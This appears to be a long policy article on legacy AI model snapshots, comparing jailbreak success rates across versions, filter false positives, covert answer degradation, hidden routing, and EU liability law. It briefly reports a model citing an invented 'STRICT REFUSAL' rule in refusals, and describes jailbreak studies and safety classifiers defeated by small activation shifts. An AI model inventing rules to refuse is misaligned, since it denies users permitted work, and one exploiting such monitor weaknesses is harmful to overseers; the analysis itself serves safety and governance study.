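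Ten requests is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be a fluke. A model that complied with 74% of such requests would comply with all ten in only about one test in 20.

Anthropic therefore had newer models that resisted the method, while customers could still use the older ones. Dubach (2026) notes that Opus 4.6 was still available in November and would not be retired before 5 February 2027. Anthropic also still listed Haiku 4.5 as active in late November. It has formally retired Opus 3, but paying subscribers can still use it in the Claude app and developers can apply for API access.

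These models were in heavy use. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, handled about 1.17 million requests to Opus 4.6 on one day in August. Haiku 4.5 reached 5 million on its busiest day that month. The Opus 4.6 requests averaged about 39,000 tokens, or very roughly 30,000 words, which looks more like software working through code or long documents than people chatting.

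Anthropic replied that adult and romantic role-play makes up less than 0.1% of conversations with Claude, according to research it published in 2025. It said it strengthens its safeguards with each new model, and that a failure on adult content doesn't imply an equal weakness in areas such as hacking or biology, which have their own safeguards.

If the 0.1% figure applied to OpenRouter's traffic, Opus 4.6 would have received at most about 1,200 such requests that day. This estimate is rough because Anthropic counted conversations, not requests, and did so before Opus 4.6 existed. People who want explicit writing may also seek out a model they hear will comply.

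The British researcher had reported the problem by email and through Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards people for finding flaws. According to Bianews, the emails TechCrunch saw contained only automatic replies. This is consistent with a July post in which Anthropic said it might respond to the mildest prohibited content only by monitoring it more closely.

### Do newer versions resist attacks better?

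The Opus 4.6 test makes old versions look weak and new ones strong, but other comparisons give a more mixed picture.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* contains one of the largest differences. The institute is a government body whose work includes attacking companies' models to test their safeguards. Its experts looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. One test took them ten minutes, using a weakness that was already public, while the other took more than seven hours and required them to invent a new jailbreak. The institute doesn't name the systems or say whether one company made both, so this isn't evidence that any particular company's old version was 40 times easier to break than its successor.

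The institute thinks a model's safety depends most on how much work the company puts into its defences, and that newer or more capable models aren't automatically safer. It found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent ones. When it compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, differences in score accounted for less than a tenth of the differences in resistance.

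That work is uneven across subjects. The institute often found it much easier to jailbreak a model on other subjects than on biological misuse. This supports Anthropic's point that explicit writing from Opus 4.6 is weak evidence about whether it would help with bioweapons, but it doesn't show that the model would refuse to write malware.

*JailMeter* (2026) tested the same 11 jailbreak methods on eight GPT models and four of Meta's Llama models. It found that the attacks generally worked less often on newer releases, especially when the models compared were from the same family. It also found that large models could be more vulnerable to sophisticated attacks because they were better at following complicated prompts.

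*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which tested eight releases in two rounds, got different results. Between the rounds, attack success rose by 8% for GPT models and 10% for Claude models, but fell by 7% for Mistral's Pixtral models and 5% for Alibaba's Qwen models. The Claude models still gave the least harmful answers in both rounds. For GPT, attacks that used images became 18% more successful and text-only attacks became 4% less successful, so testing only text would have shown an improvement.

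*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) is the most detailed comparison. Franco ran two kinds of automated attack on three Anthropic models, using the same 7,826 harmful requests each time, and counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five AI judges found the answer harmful. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, with the oldest model on the left.

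| Type of request | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Criminal and economic | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |

The newest model did worst overall. This is partly because Fable 5 replied to only 56% of the attempts, against 76% for Fable 5.1 and 91% for Opus 4.8, and an empty reply can't be harmful. Among the attempts that got a reply, the more laborious of the two attacks worked about equally well on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and slightly better on Fable 5.1. The simpler attack worked on 0.7% of those attempts for Fable 5 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1, a gap that is hard to explain by the number of refusals.

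Franco used a different AI model to attack Fable 5.1, and so is more certain of the direction of the change than of its size. The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how many judges must vote that an answer is harmful. Opus 4.8 does worst if one or two votes are enough. Fable 5 does best regardless of the number required.

A newer version can be safer against one kind of misuse and more dangerous for another. In these results, attacks using cybersecurity requests like the malware jailbreak worked about eight times as often on Opus 4.8 as on Fable 5.1. For criminal and economic requests, moving everyone to Fable 5.1 would have made attacks more likely to succeed. The insurer's provider has to test the particular weakness on both versions before it can say the old one is more dangerous.

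### Counting only the added danger

An old version may be easier to jailbreak, but a provider can argue that this matters only if it gives attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic made this argument when older models matched the Fable 5 demonstration in its tests.

Anthropic has since built this argument into a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS. The scale scores a jailbreak on four axes:

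- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has.
- Breadth: how many different targets or hacking tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill he needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily he can get hold of the technique.

Adding the scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level but not lower it. But if the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0 without further scoring, even if it is public and anyone can use it.

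Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored higher because it gave attackers something new. A jailbreak that produces the same output today scores zero, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

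On this reasoning, a pinned model should become less dangerous with age even if nobody fixes it. Its weights don't change, so it gets no better at writing malware, while attackers' other tools keep improving. Some of those tools are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. The UK AI Security Institute cites outside estimates that these models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in late 2025. The insurer had been using its snapshot for eight months when the jailbreak was discovered, so an open-weight model may already have been about as good as the snapshot at writing malware.

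The provider should therefore worry most about weaknesses in its newest and most capable snapshots. The institute describes a related idea, the "adaptation buffer", which is the time between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and attackers being able to use it. Strong safeguards on the best models can lengthen that time, which gives defenders a chance to prepare.

A jailbreak's score can also rise. If a technique took months of specialist work and only a trusted researcher knows it, it scores zero for discoverability, but it gets full marks once somebody publishes it. Reviewers may also raise the level if the problem has no quick fix. That could apply to a pinned model if the provider has promised not to change the weights and can't build a working filter.

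The scale covers only hacking, so it gives no score to the explicit writing that TechCrunch got from Opus 4.6.

### A worked example

The argument about added danger can be written as a formula:

$$\text{added harm} = A \times (p_{old} - p_{alt}) \times h$$

Here *A* is the number of attempts to misuse the old version, *p*<sub>old</sub> is the share that succeed, *p*<sub>alt</sub> is the share that would succeed on the best alternative, and *h* is the average harm per success.

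Suppose criminals make 2,000 attempts a month to get working malware from the insurer's snapshot, and 30% succeed. Each success causes £10,000 of damage, for a total of £6 million a month. If the criminals would succeed 25% of the time on the best alternative, the snapshot adds 2,000 × 0.05 × £10,000, or £1 million a month. If they would succeed only 5% of the time elsewhere, it adds £5 million. The snapshot is equally easy to jailbreak in both cases, but withdrawing it prevents five times as much damage in the second.

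The provider can measure the success rate on its own snapshot, but it has to test other companies' models to find an attacker's best alternative. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives some idea of how much these models differ. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it works more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. It found many universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none in Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or the older Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. An attacker who wants a universal jailbreak may therefore do better with another company's current model than with an old version of Claude or GPT, though a longer search might still find one in the old versions.

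One of the formula's large simplifications is that it assigns the same harm to every success, although a newer model may write more effective malware. Suppose 30% of jailbreak attempts succeed on the old snapshot and each success does £10,000 of damage, while only 10% succeed on a newer model but each does £40,000. An average attempt then does £3,000 of damage with the old model and £4,000 with the new one, so a criminal who can use either does more damage with the new one, even though the old one is three times as easy to jailbreak.

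An attacker can also keep trying. If attempts are independent and each has a 30% chance of success, an attacker who needs only one working program has a 99.9% chance of getting it within 20 attempts. At 10% per attempt, he still has an 88% chance. A lower success rate protects people much better if the provider closes his account after the first few attempts, or if he needs many correct answers.

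The formula also assumes that every attacker will move to the best alternative, but some won't know which model that is and others won't bother. If half the criminals in the first example gave up when the provider withdrew the snapshot, the other half would make 1,000 attempts elsewhere and cause £2.5 million of damage at a 25% success rate. The withdrawal would then prevent £3.5 million of damage a month instead of £1 million. There is very little public evidence on how many attackers give up, so a provider's estimate of added harm can be small or large depending on what it assumes.

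### People who aren't choosing between models

The added-harm argument works best for someone, such as a ransomware author, who is looking for harmful output and doesn't care where it comes from. A distressed person usually talks to the chatbot he knows, and may be attached to it, as some of GPT-4o's users were. If it encourages his delusions, it harms him just as much even if a rival's model would have done the same.

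He thinks the old version should be compared with the model that would replace it in the same app. Suppose a companionship app has 10,000 conversations a month with distressed users. The old version encourages a delusion in 3% of these conversations and the new version in 1%, so keeping the old version means 200 more harmful conversations a month. If the provider instead compared the old version with a rival's model that encouraged delusions in 5% of such conversations, the formula would give a negative number, as though the old version were protecting these users.

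Explicit writing can fall on either side of this distinction. An adult who wants it can easily find it elsewhere, so Opus 4.6 adds almost no danger. The British researcher was mainly worried about children and teenagers. Anthropic requires users to be 18, but Begeek cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 3% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they had used Claude. A teenager who is looking for explicit writing can also find it elsewhere. But if a teenager is using an app for something else and gets an explicit reply, the model has exposed them to writing they weren't looking for, even if it's available elsewhere. TechCrunch's ten requests asked for explicit content outright, so they don't show how often users would get it without asking.

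Colorado recently made chatbot operators responsible for protecting minors on their own services. According to Begeek, operators must estimate users' ages and prevent explicit content if they know a user is a minor.

### When every provider points to the others

The argument can also stop companies from fixing a weakness they share. Suppose two providers each sell an old snapshot with the same malware jailbreak. Each snapshot gets 1,000 attempts a month, 30% of them succeed, and each success again does £10,000 of damage. Each provider concludes that its own snapshot adds no harm, because attackers would do as well on the other's model. Both leave the jailbreak unfixed, and the total damage is £6 million a month. If both cut the success rate to 5%, the damage would fall to £1 million a month. Neither provider counts that £5 million saving, because neither can achieve it alone.

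When there are more companies, one company's weak model can become an excuse for all the others. At present they could point to Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A provider could reply that this is a reason for common rules, and that it shouldn't have to disrupt its customers' software for no benefit. That defence is reasonable if equally capable models are open to the same attack. It is much weaker for the company with the most capable model, because attackers who lose access to that model have to use a worse one.

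A provider can avoid part of this problem by comparing an old snapshot with its newest model, since it controls both. In Franco's figures, cybersecurity attacks succeeded about eight percentage points more often on Opus 4.8 than on Fable 5.1, which is a reason to filter those requests on the older model or move customers off it. For criminal and economic requests, attacks succeeded more often on Fable 5.1, so moving customers to it would not reduce that danger unless Anthropic fixed it first.

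## Whether a changing filter still leaves the customer with a frozen model

A provider that promises a frozen model may be promising that the weights won't change or that the answers won't. The difference matters once the provider adds a filter, which can change the answers without changing the weights. Anthropic's *All models*, a documentation page from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, advised customers to use specific versions in production "to ensure consistent behavior", which sounds like a promise about answers. Under Anthropic's current documentation, the weights stay fixed but the safety classifiers around them can change.

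A provider that promised only to keep the weights fixed can add a new filter without breaking its promise, but one that promised to keep the answers fixed breaks it the first time the filter blocks a harmless claim.

A provider could promise to keep a model's weights unchanged or to keep its answers unchanged, but neither promise works well if taken strictly. A provider could keep the first promise while sending every request to another model. The second would rule out every filter and many server repairs, and answers vary somewhat even when nobody changes anything.

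It would be more useful for providers to promise that each request gets either the pinned model's own answer or a clear notice that it did not get one. The insurer could write software to handle the notices, and its test results would still apply to the drafts it received. Visible blocks on the API meet this standard, but the interventions that caused the most anger in 2025 and 2026 did not.

### What the insurer's software has to handle

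Suppose the provider turns on a filter against the malware jailbreak overnight, and the next morning a customer files an insurance claim for a ransomware attack. If the filter blocks that request before the model starts answering, Anthropic's newer models return a response with no text. Software written before the filter existed might save the empty text as a finished letter.

The insurer therefore needs to check why the model stopped before using a draft. Anthropic labels most classifier refusals with a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", but some have none. It also gives a written explanation but warns that the wording can change, so a program shouldn't depend on it.

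Text the insurer didn't write, such as a claimant's attachment, could trigger a block. The classifiers on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

A filter could also stop the whole tool. One of Anthropic's categories covers requests for the model's internal reasoning, which rivals could use to train their own models. An insurer that has to justify its decisions might well have told the model to fill in a "reasoning" field beside each draft, and Anthropic lists such a field among the common triggers. If the provider applied this filter to the insurer's snapshot, many or all of its claims could come back without a draft. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category and charges for the refusals. It advises customers to ask for a short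 explanation instead, but the insurer would have to change its instructions to do that, and then rerun its old claims even though the weights were the same.

With fallback, another model answers when the filter blocks a request. The handler waits longer because the refused attempt comes first. If the fallback model has reached its usage limit, the insurer still gets the refusal, which could easily happen when a new filter starts sending that model a large batch of claims. If the filter stops a streamed answer partway through, the fallback model continues from the text already written, so two models may have written one letter. The insurer can choose a fallback model that it has tested, but those tests won't cover a letter begun by one model and finished by another.

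### How many harmless requests a filter blocks

Suppose a provider handles a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. Its filter blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 0.4% of the harmless ones. Each day it blocks 95 harmful requests and about 4,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 43 blocked requests is harmful.

Software that calls the model many times for one task suffers more. If *f* is the false-positive rate and the task needs *n* independent calls, the chance that the filter interrupts it is

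$$1-(1-f)^n$$

The table compares the 0.4% rate with a rate of 0.05%, both close to the figures Anthropic reported for its filters in 2025 and 2026.

| False-positive rate | Harmless requests blocked per day | Share of blocks that are correct | Chance of interrupting a 50-call task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | about 4,000 | 2.3% | 18% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 16% | 2.5% |

The last column assumes that the filter's decisions are independent across calls, which is often wrong. If all 50 calls include the same forensic report, the filter may block all of them or none. In the extreme case, a 0.4% rate would interrupt only 0.4% of tasks, but retrying those tasks wouldn't help because every call would fail.

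False positives also cluster by subject. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, the insurer would expect the filter to block 12 of its 3,000 old claims. If 60 of the 3,000 involve hacking and all 12 blocked claims are among them, the department that handles those claims loses a fifth of its drafts, while the company's overall figures hardly change.

Loosening a filter can also harm customers. In a hypothetical example from tianpan.co, a company relies on its provider's filter to catch 99% of a certain kind of forbidden request. The provider then adjusts the filter to reduce needless refusals, and the catch rate falls to 92%, so eight times as many forbidden requests get through. Such a change is hard to detect because users complain about refusals, while a harmful answer looks like any other until someone is hurt. A customer that built its own safeguards around the old filter needs to know when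 the provider loosens it as well as when the provider tightens it.

### Whether outsiders can tell what changed

If a provider changes a filter after a safety test, customers need to know whether the result still applies. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, examined whether the public documentation of 13 providers (seven model developers and six hosting companies) lets an outsider link a published safety test to the system in service. It looked for three things:

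- the exact version that the provider tested;
- an identifier in the API that shows which version is answering;
- a clear account of when a change in behaviour leads to new tests or limits what the old ones show.

None of the 13 met the full standard. The audit also included four small experiments on live systems, which covered safety responses that redirect the user without refusing, differences between services offering DeepSeek V3, differences between languages on one service, and changes over 30 days. Behaviour could vary in all these ways, but the experiments couldn't establish why. The main finding is about documentation, so it doesn't show that any provider tested one model and sold another.

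*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reached a similar result for nine companies that sell their own models. OpenAI sells gpt-5-2025-08-07 through its API, but its safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" without stating which of the two that snapshot corresponds to. Anthropic came closest, stating in its report on Opus 4.7 that it tested the final released snapshot, although some of the figures are the highest from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Even so, a customer can't check that the weights, added instructions and classifiers now in use match the ones tested.

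Abraham and Bucknall count an undisclosed filter change as a "silent update" even if the weights stay the same. Only two of the nine companies they studied explicitly flagged safety-related changes in their release notes. One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence. The scores measure what companies publish, not how carefully they manage changes internally.

OpenAI has offered customers a code called a system fingerprint, which is meant to identify the configuration behind a response. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) tested whether customers could rely on it in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*. They collected 69,600 responses from six OpenAI model names between 11 March and 10 May 2026, using one prompt with fixed settings. The pinned snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 returned 163 different codes, and the most common appeared in only 8.4% of responses.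 The most stable snapshot returned 37 different codes.

A change in these codes doesn't show that the weights, filters or answers changed. OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the codes cover, and different hardware might be enough to produce a new one. They also change too often for the insurer to use them to detect a new filter, and OpenAI has marked them as deprecated.

The model's explanation for a refusal doesn't help much either. *The name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared two routes to a model. On one route, about one refusal in ten cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that didn't appear in the logged instructions. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden layer may have added it, and the caller couldn't tell which.

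### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Most of Fable 5's filters blocked a request openly or passed it to another model. For some requests about building advanced AI models, Anthropic deliberately made the answer worse without telling the user. The system card, the safety report published with the model, described this restriction, but users could not tell when it applied. According to the passage quoted by Interconnects, the methods included changing the prompt, using steering vectors (which shift the model's internal activity while it answers), and fine-tuning only a small set of weights.

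Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reported that researchers protested within hours of the release. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the policy "secret sabotage". By the next day Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the limits visible. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

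Anthropic had defended the restriction by arguing that using Claude to develop competing models already broke its terms, and that enforcing them through safeguards would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". This argument better explains why it limited the answers than why it hid the limits. Presumably, someone who sees a refusal will rephrase the question or use another model, while someone who gets a poor answer may not realise that the answer was limited.

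Secrecy has the same effect on honest customers. A company that got a weakened answer might spend days looking for a fault in its own code. Its tests might not help, because a measure such as *RADE*'s *D* counts changes in the type of outcome and would be zero as long as the model still gave some answer.

The restriction was in place when Fable 5 went on sale, so it wasn't a later change to a pinned model. But with the fine-tuning method, altered weights would have answered flagged requests under the same model name, and customers would not have been told.

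### ChatGPT's rerouting of GPT-4o conversations

The other dispute concerned the ChatGPT app, where users chose GPT-4o from a menu and could not pin a snapshot. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. This would happen "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI said it was doing this because reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests and were harder to manipulate.

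Later that month, paying users complained that ChatGPT was switching models without telling them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing the system. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), he said the switch applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked". The Decoder noted that his description covered sensitive and emotional topics in general, not just acute distress. Users couldn't turn the routing off, according to *OpenAI is routing GPT-4o to safety models when it detects harmful activities*, a reposted news report.

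OpenAI had therefore announced the policy but had not labelled the individual answers. Neither the announcement nor Turley's statement explains why. A label might embarrass someone in distress, or encourage them to reword the message until GPT-4o answered. But without one, a user who had come to trust GPT-4o's manner would suddenly get a different one at a bad moment, with no explanation.

The substitute model also changed. By October, OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) described a switch to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, when the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a model without reasoning.

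This case shows that a promise not to change a model's weights can give customers little assurance. GPT-4o's weights could have stayed the same while another model answered the messages that mattered most to the user.

Anthropic's apps show that a provider can reroute requests openly. When the apps switch a request from Opus 5 to an older model, they notify the user and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, according to Anthropic. A provider may have good reason to keep a filter's training examples and thresholds secret, since attackers could use them, but it can still tell people when the filter has acted.

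### Making filter changes easier to live with

A provider could give its filters version numbers, as it does its models. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a system that already does this. Its developers never alter a released filter. They run several versions side by side, send each customer's requests to the appropriate one, and can return to an earlier version immediately if a new one causes problems.

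But an attacker could also choose last month's filter, which doesn't stop the jailbreak. The provider could let customers delay changes meant to reduce false positives but make urgent blocks compulsory. It could also put the filter's version number in every response, even if customers can't choose the version. If the number of claims blocked each day then rose from one to twelve, the insurer could see at once whether a new filter had arrived that morning.

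Filters that read a model's internal numbers, such as Anthropic's probes, also have to match its snapshot. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, tested such safety classifiers by shifting those numbers by an angle of about one degree. A standard score for telling harmful text from harmless fell from 85% to 50%, no better than chance. The classifiers' average confidence fell by only 14%, so ordinary monitoring might have missed the failure. The shifts were artificial, not real model updates, but the results suggest that a provider should test and version such a filter together with its snapshot.

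Advance notice suits routine changes. The provider could run a new filter in shadow mode first, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, then tell each customer which of its requests the filter would have stopped. The insurer could reword its instructions or ask for an exemption before any handler lost a draft. Early notice of an urgent fix would also warn attackers, so the provider would have to announce the fix when it took effect or soon afterwards. Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring providers to disclose changes to classifiers, added instructions and routing within a fixed period.

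Until then, customers can watch for changes themselves. tianpan.co recommends sending the same set of fifty to a few hundred borderline prompts every day and recording which ones the system refuses. The insurer could base its prompts on old ransomware claims. It should be careful with prompts that ask for malware, since OpenAI can cut off customers who repeatedly send high-risk requests.

Reports of blocked requests would save some of this work. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced a Safety Usage Dashboard, which shows customers their blocked requests, using the identifiers they attach to their end users. If the insurer had been sending these identifiers, it could see whether the blocks came from one claimant or many. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention showing which filter acted or when that filter last changed, and the insurer would need both to tell a claimant's misbehavior from a new false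 positive.

In the same month, OpenAI began to offer moderation scores for both the request and the answer. Customers can use them to set their own thresholds, so a homework app could block more than a claims tool does. It is safe to let customers make filtering stricter. But if any customer could loosen the provider's own filter, an attacker would open an account and choose the loosest setting, so a provider needs to know who the customer is before allowing this.

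Vetting programmes are meant to solve that problem. Anthropic has one for defensive security work and another for life-science research. OpenAI offers approved defenders two levels of access through its Daybreak programme. The lower level covers work such as malware analysis, and the higher one provides specially trained models for authorised attacks on a customer's own systems. A provider can also use a separate model name for each level of filtering, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so that customers know what to expect.

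If the insurer qualified for an exemption, the tool might be able to handle hacking claims again. But the filter would then also stop protecting the tool against a claimant who hid the jailbreak in an attachment, so the insurer would need to check attachments some other way. Anthropic's security programme covers Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but not yet Opus 5.5, so an insurer that upgraded to Opus 5.5 could lose its exemption and find its ransomware claims blocked again.

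## Who answers for a known weakness that stays in service

Suppose the provider emails the insurer to say that its pinned snapshot is vulnerable to the malware jailbreak, that a newer snapshot resists it, and that the old one will stay in service for another six months. Retesting the claims tool would take three weeks and nobody has the time, so the insurer keeps using the old one. Two months later a criminal uses the jailbreak and harms a stranger.

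The provider kept selling the snapshot and the insurer kept using it after both knew about the weakness. In the European Union, the stranger's chances of compensation depend partly on a product liability law that applies from 9 December 2026. Nobody yet knows how courts will apply it to a pinned model.

### Is a model behind an API a product?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It makes a manufacturer pay for damage caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer wasn't negligent. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

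The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), cited here as it stood shortly before publication, defines software as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, include AI systems and software that people use through the cloud. That seems to cover a model served over an API. But the recitals exclude services as such, and information, such as the contents of an e-book.

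A provider could therefore argue that it sells a service, but this looks weak because the recitals expressly include software supplied as a service. The argument that a harmful answer is only information is harder to dismiss, because a claimant would have to persuade the court that the defect was in the software that produced the answer. The provider might also point out that the recitals mention AI systems, while EU law distinguishes a model from a system built on it.

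The new rules may not cover the insurer's snapshot at all. They apply only to products first supplied in the EU after 8 December 2026, and this snapshot had been on sale for eight months when the researcher reported the jailbreak. If it went on sale before that date, the 1985 rules would probably still apply to it, even for damage in 2027. The meaning of "product" was uncertain under those rules, which is one reason the EU replaced them. For a while, liability will therefore be least certain for the oldest snapshots.

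A patch could in theory bring an old snapshot under the new rules, because a software update that substantially modifies a product makes it a new product. Unless product safety law sets a different test, an update counts as substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer hadn't foreseen in its risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk. A patch that only closed the jailbreak wouldn't meet the second condition, so the rule gives providers little reason to avoid safety patches.

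### The missing update

Suppose instead that the provider first sold the snapshot in January 2027. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. The provider might argue that its snapshot was as safe as anyone could expect in January and became unsafe only when attackers got better.

The directive removes that defence if the defect is a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe and the manufacturer still controls the product. Control includes the ability to supply updates, whether or not the manufacturer uses it. A provider that runs the model on its own servers has that ability. OpenAI describes "legacy" models as ones that no longer receive updates, but it would still control them under this definition.

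Control also affects how a court judges the defect. A product is defective if it doesn't offer the safety that the public is entitled to expect. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product after releasing it, the court considers when that control ended. A provider controls an API snapshot until retiring it, so a court could judge the snapshot partly by what people had come to expect by 2028. The release of a safer version doesn't by itself make the old one defective, which gives the provider some protection.

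Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific knowledge. It would be hard to use after the researcher's report, because the provider still controlled the snapshot when the jailbreak became known. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, so the provider couldn't rely on its own staff having missed the report. Member states may withdraw this defence for some kinds of product.

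The recitals excuse a manufacturer when a product's owner doesn't install a safety update. The provider might say that it supplied an update, the newer snapshot, and the insurer declined it. But the recitals' example fits a phone better than a pinned model. A phone maker can't easily change a phone the customer already has, whereas the provider runs the old snapshot itself for every request and could filter it or shut it down.

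The provider's promise not to change the weights doesn't help it much either. The directive's list of defences includes compliance with legal requirements, but not compliance with a promise to a customer. The promise also allows the provider to add a filter, which might count as the necessary update. The directive makes the provider liable for some of the damage if the lack of an update leaves the product defective, but it doesn't require an update, and the provider can choose how to prevent the defect.

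The warning email wouldn't protect the provider from the stranger's claim. Under the recitals, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The email might also help the stranger. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the researcher's report and the provider's tests. If the provider doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

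### Which victims could claim

Under the directive, people can claim compensation but companies cannot, and only some kinds of damage are covered. The table applies those limits to the harms a pinned model might cause.

| Harm | Does the directive cover this kind of damage? |
|---|---|
| A user develops a diagnosed psychological illness after the model feeds his delusions | Yes |
| Malware destroys a family's photographs | Yes, if the family can't recover them at no cost |
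| Malware locks a hospital's records | Not the hospital's loss, but an injured patient could claim |
| The insurer's tool wrongly rejects a burst-pipe claim | No, because the loss is purely financial |

The user in the first row would still have to link his illness to the model. If technical complexity made that excessively difficult, he would need to show only that the link was likely, and the provider could then try to disprove it. The families suing OpenAI over GPT-4o are in the United States, so this rule doesn't help them.

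The malware victims have a further problem, because a criminal came between the model and the damage. A third party's contribution to the harm doesn't relieve a manufacturer of liability under the directive, and the recitals give the example of someone exploiting a security flaw in a product. But that typically means an attack on the product's own user, such as a burglar hacking a smart lock, whereas a criminal who gets malware from a model uses it against somebody else. The provider could argue that using a kitchen knife in a robbery doesn't make the knife defective. The victim could answer that the provider built refusals and filters to prevent exactly this use, and that courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage has failed to do so. It is unclear which argument would win.

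The insurer might itself bring a claim, because the directive lets whoever takes over an injured person's legal rights do so. If the insurer had paid a family for the lost photographs and acquired their rights under the policy, it could in principle sue the company that supplies its claims tool.

These limits also affect the provider's decision. Suppose that keeping the snapshot for three more months would cause €5 million of damage, €4 million to businesses and €1 million to individuals. Shutting it down would cost customers €3 million in disruption and the provider €500,000 in revenue, which is less overall than the damage it would prevent. The provider would also save money by shutting it down if individuals could recover their full €1 million. If they could recover only €300,000, because some can't prove the link, the provider would save money by leaving the snapshot in service.

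### The insurer's share

If the criminal opened his own account with the provider, the insurer's decision to stay on the old snapshot didn't cause the damage. At most, the insurer was one of the customers for whom the provider kept the snapshot available.

The position changes if the criminal was a claimant who sent the jailbreak through the insurer's tool. A company that develops software for its own use can count as a manufacturer, so the insurer might be liable for the tool and the provider for the model inside it. The victim could then recover the full amount from either. For example, if the victim collects the full €40,000 in damages from the provider and national law assigns 30% to the insurer, the provider could recover €12,000 from the insurer. The insurer's share might well be larger, because the insurer had read the warning and done nothing.

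The provider could try to blame the insurer for choosing the snapshot. A component maker has a defence if the defect came from the finished product's design or from its manufacturer's instructions. But the insurer only selected the snapshot, and the weakness was already in the weights.

Neither company can use a contract to limit the victim's rights under the directive, but the two can usually agree on how to divide the cost between themselves, as far as national law allows. The European Union expressly lets small software companies agree that a manufacturer using their software won't seek to recover compensation from them. OpenAI and Anthropic are far too big for that rule, but a court might still uphold a similar clause in their favour, because the directive leaves such claims between companies largely to national law.

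A useful contract could therefore require the provider to tell the insurer about a serious weakness in the snapshot it uses, and give the insurer a fixed period to move off it. The contract could also settle who pays for retesting, and whether the insurer takes on more liability if it keeps using the snapshot after that period. Besides the safety exception to OpenAI's notice periods, a customer should check whether its own contract lets the provider suspend one account, one feature or the whole model, because recovering from each takes different work.

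The insurer is the better judge of how long its tests will take, but it shouldn't decide how long the snapshot stays in service. It can't see attacks coming from other accounts, and most of the people at risk have no contract with it. The provider knows more about those attacks and can act for all its customers at once. But it also earns money from the snapshot, which is a reason to let an outside authority overrule it.

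### What the Cyber Resilience Act asks of software makers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for software and connected devices. Most of the rules apply from 11 December 2027. They show how lawmakers have handled the conflict between security and stability in other software.

Under the Act, manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities without delay, in proportion to the risk, and must supply security updates separately from new features where technically feasible. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), written by its staff and not an official position, gives a PDF reader as an example where separation isn't feasible. The part of the reader that interprets files has a flaw, and the safer replacement is stricter, so it rejects some files that used to open. The manufacturer may ship the fix and the changed behaviour together because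 it can't separate them.

The same problem is worse with a weight patch, because engineers can't be sure which answers it will change. A filter is closer to the separate security update that the Act favors.

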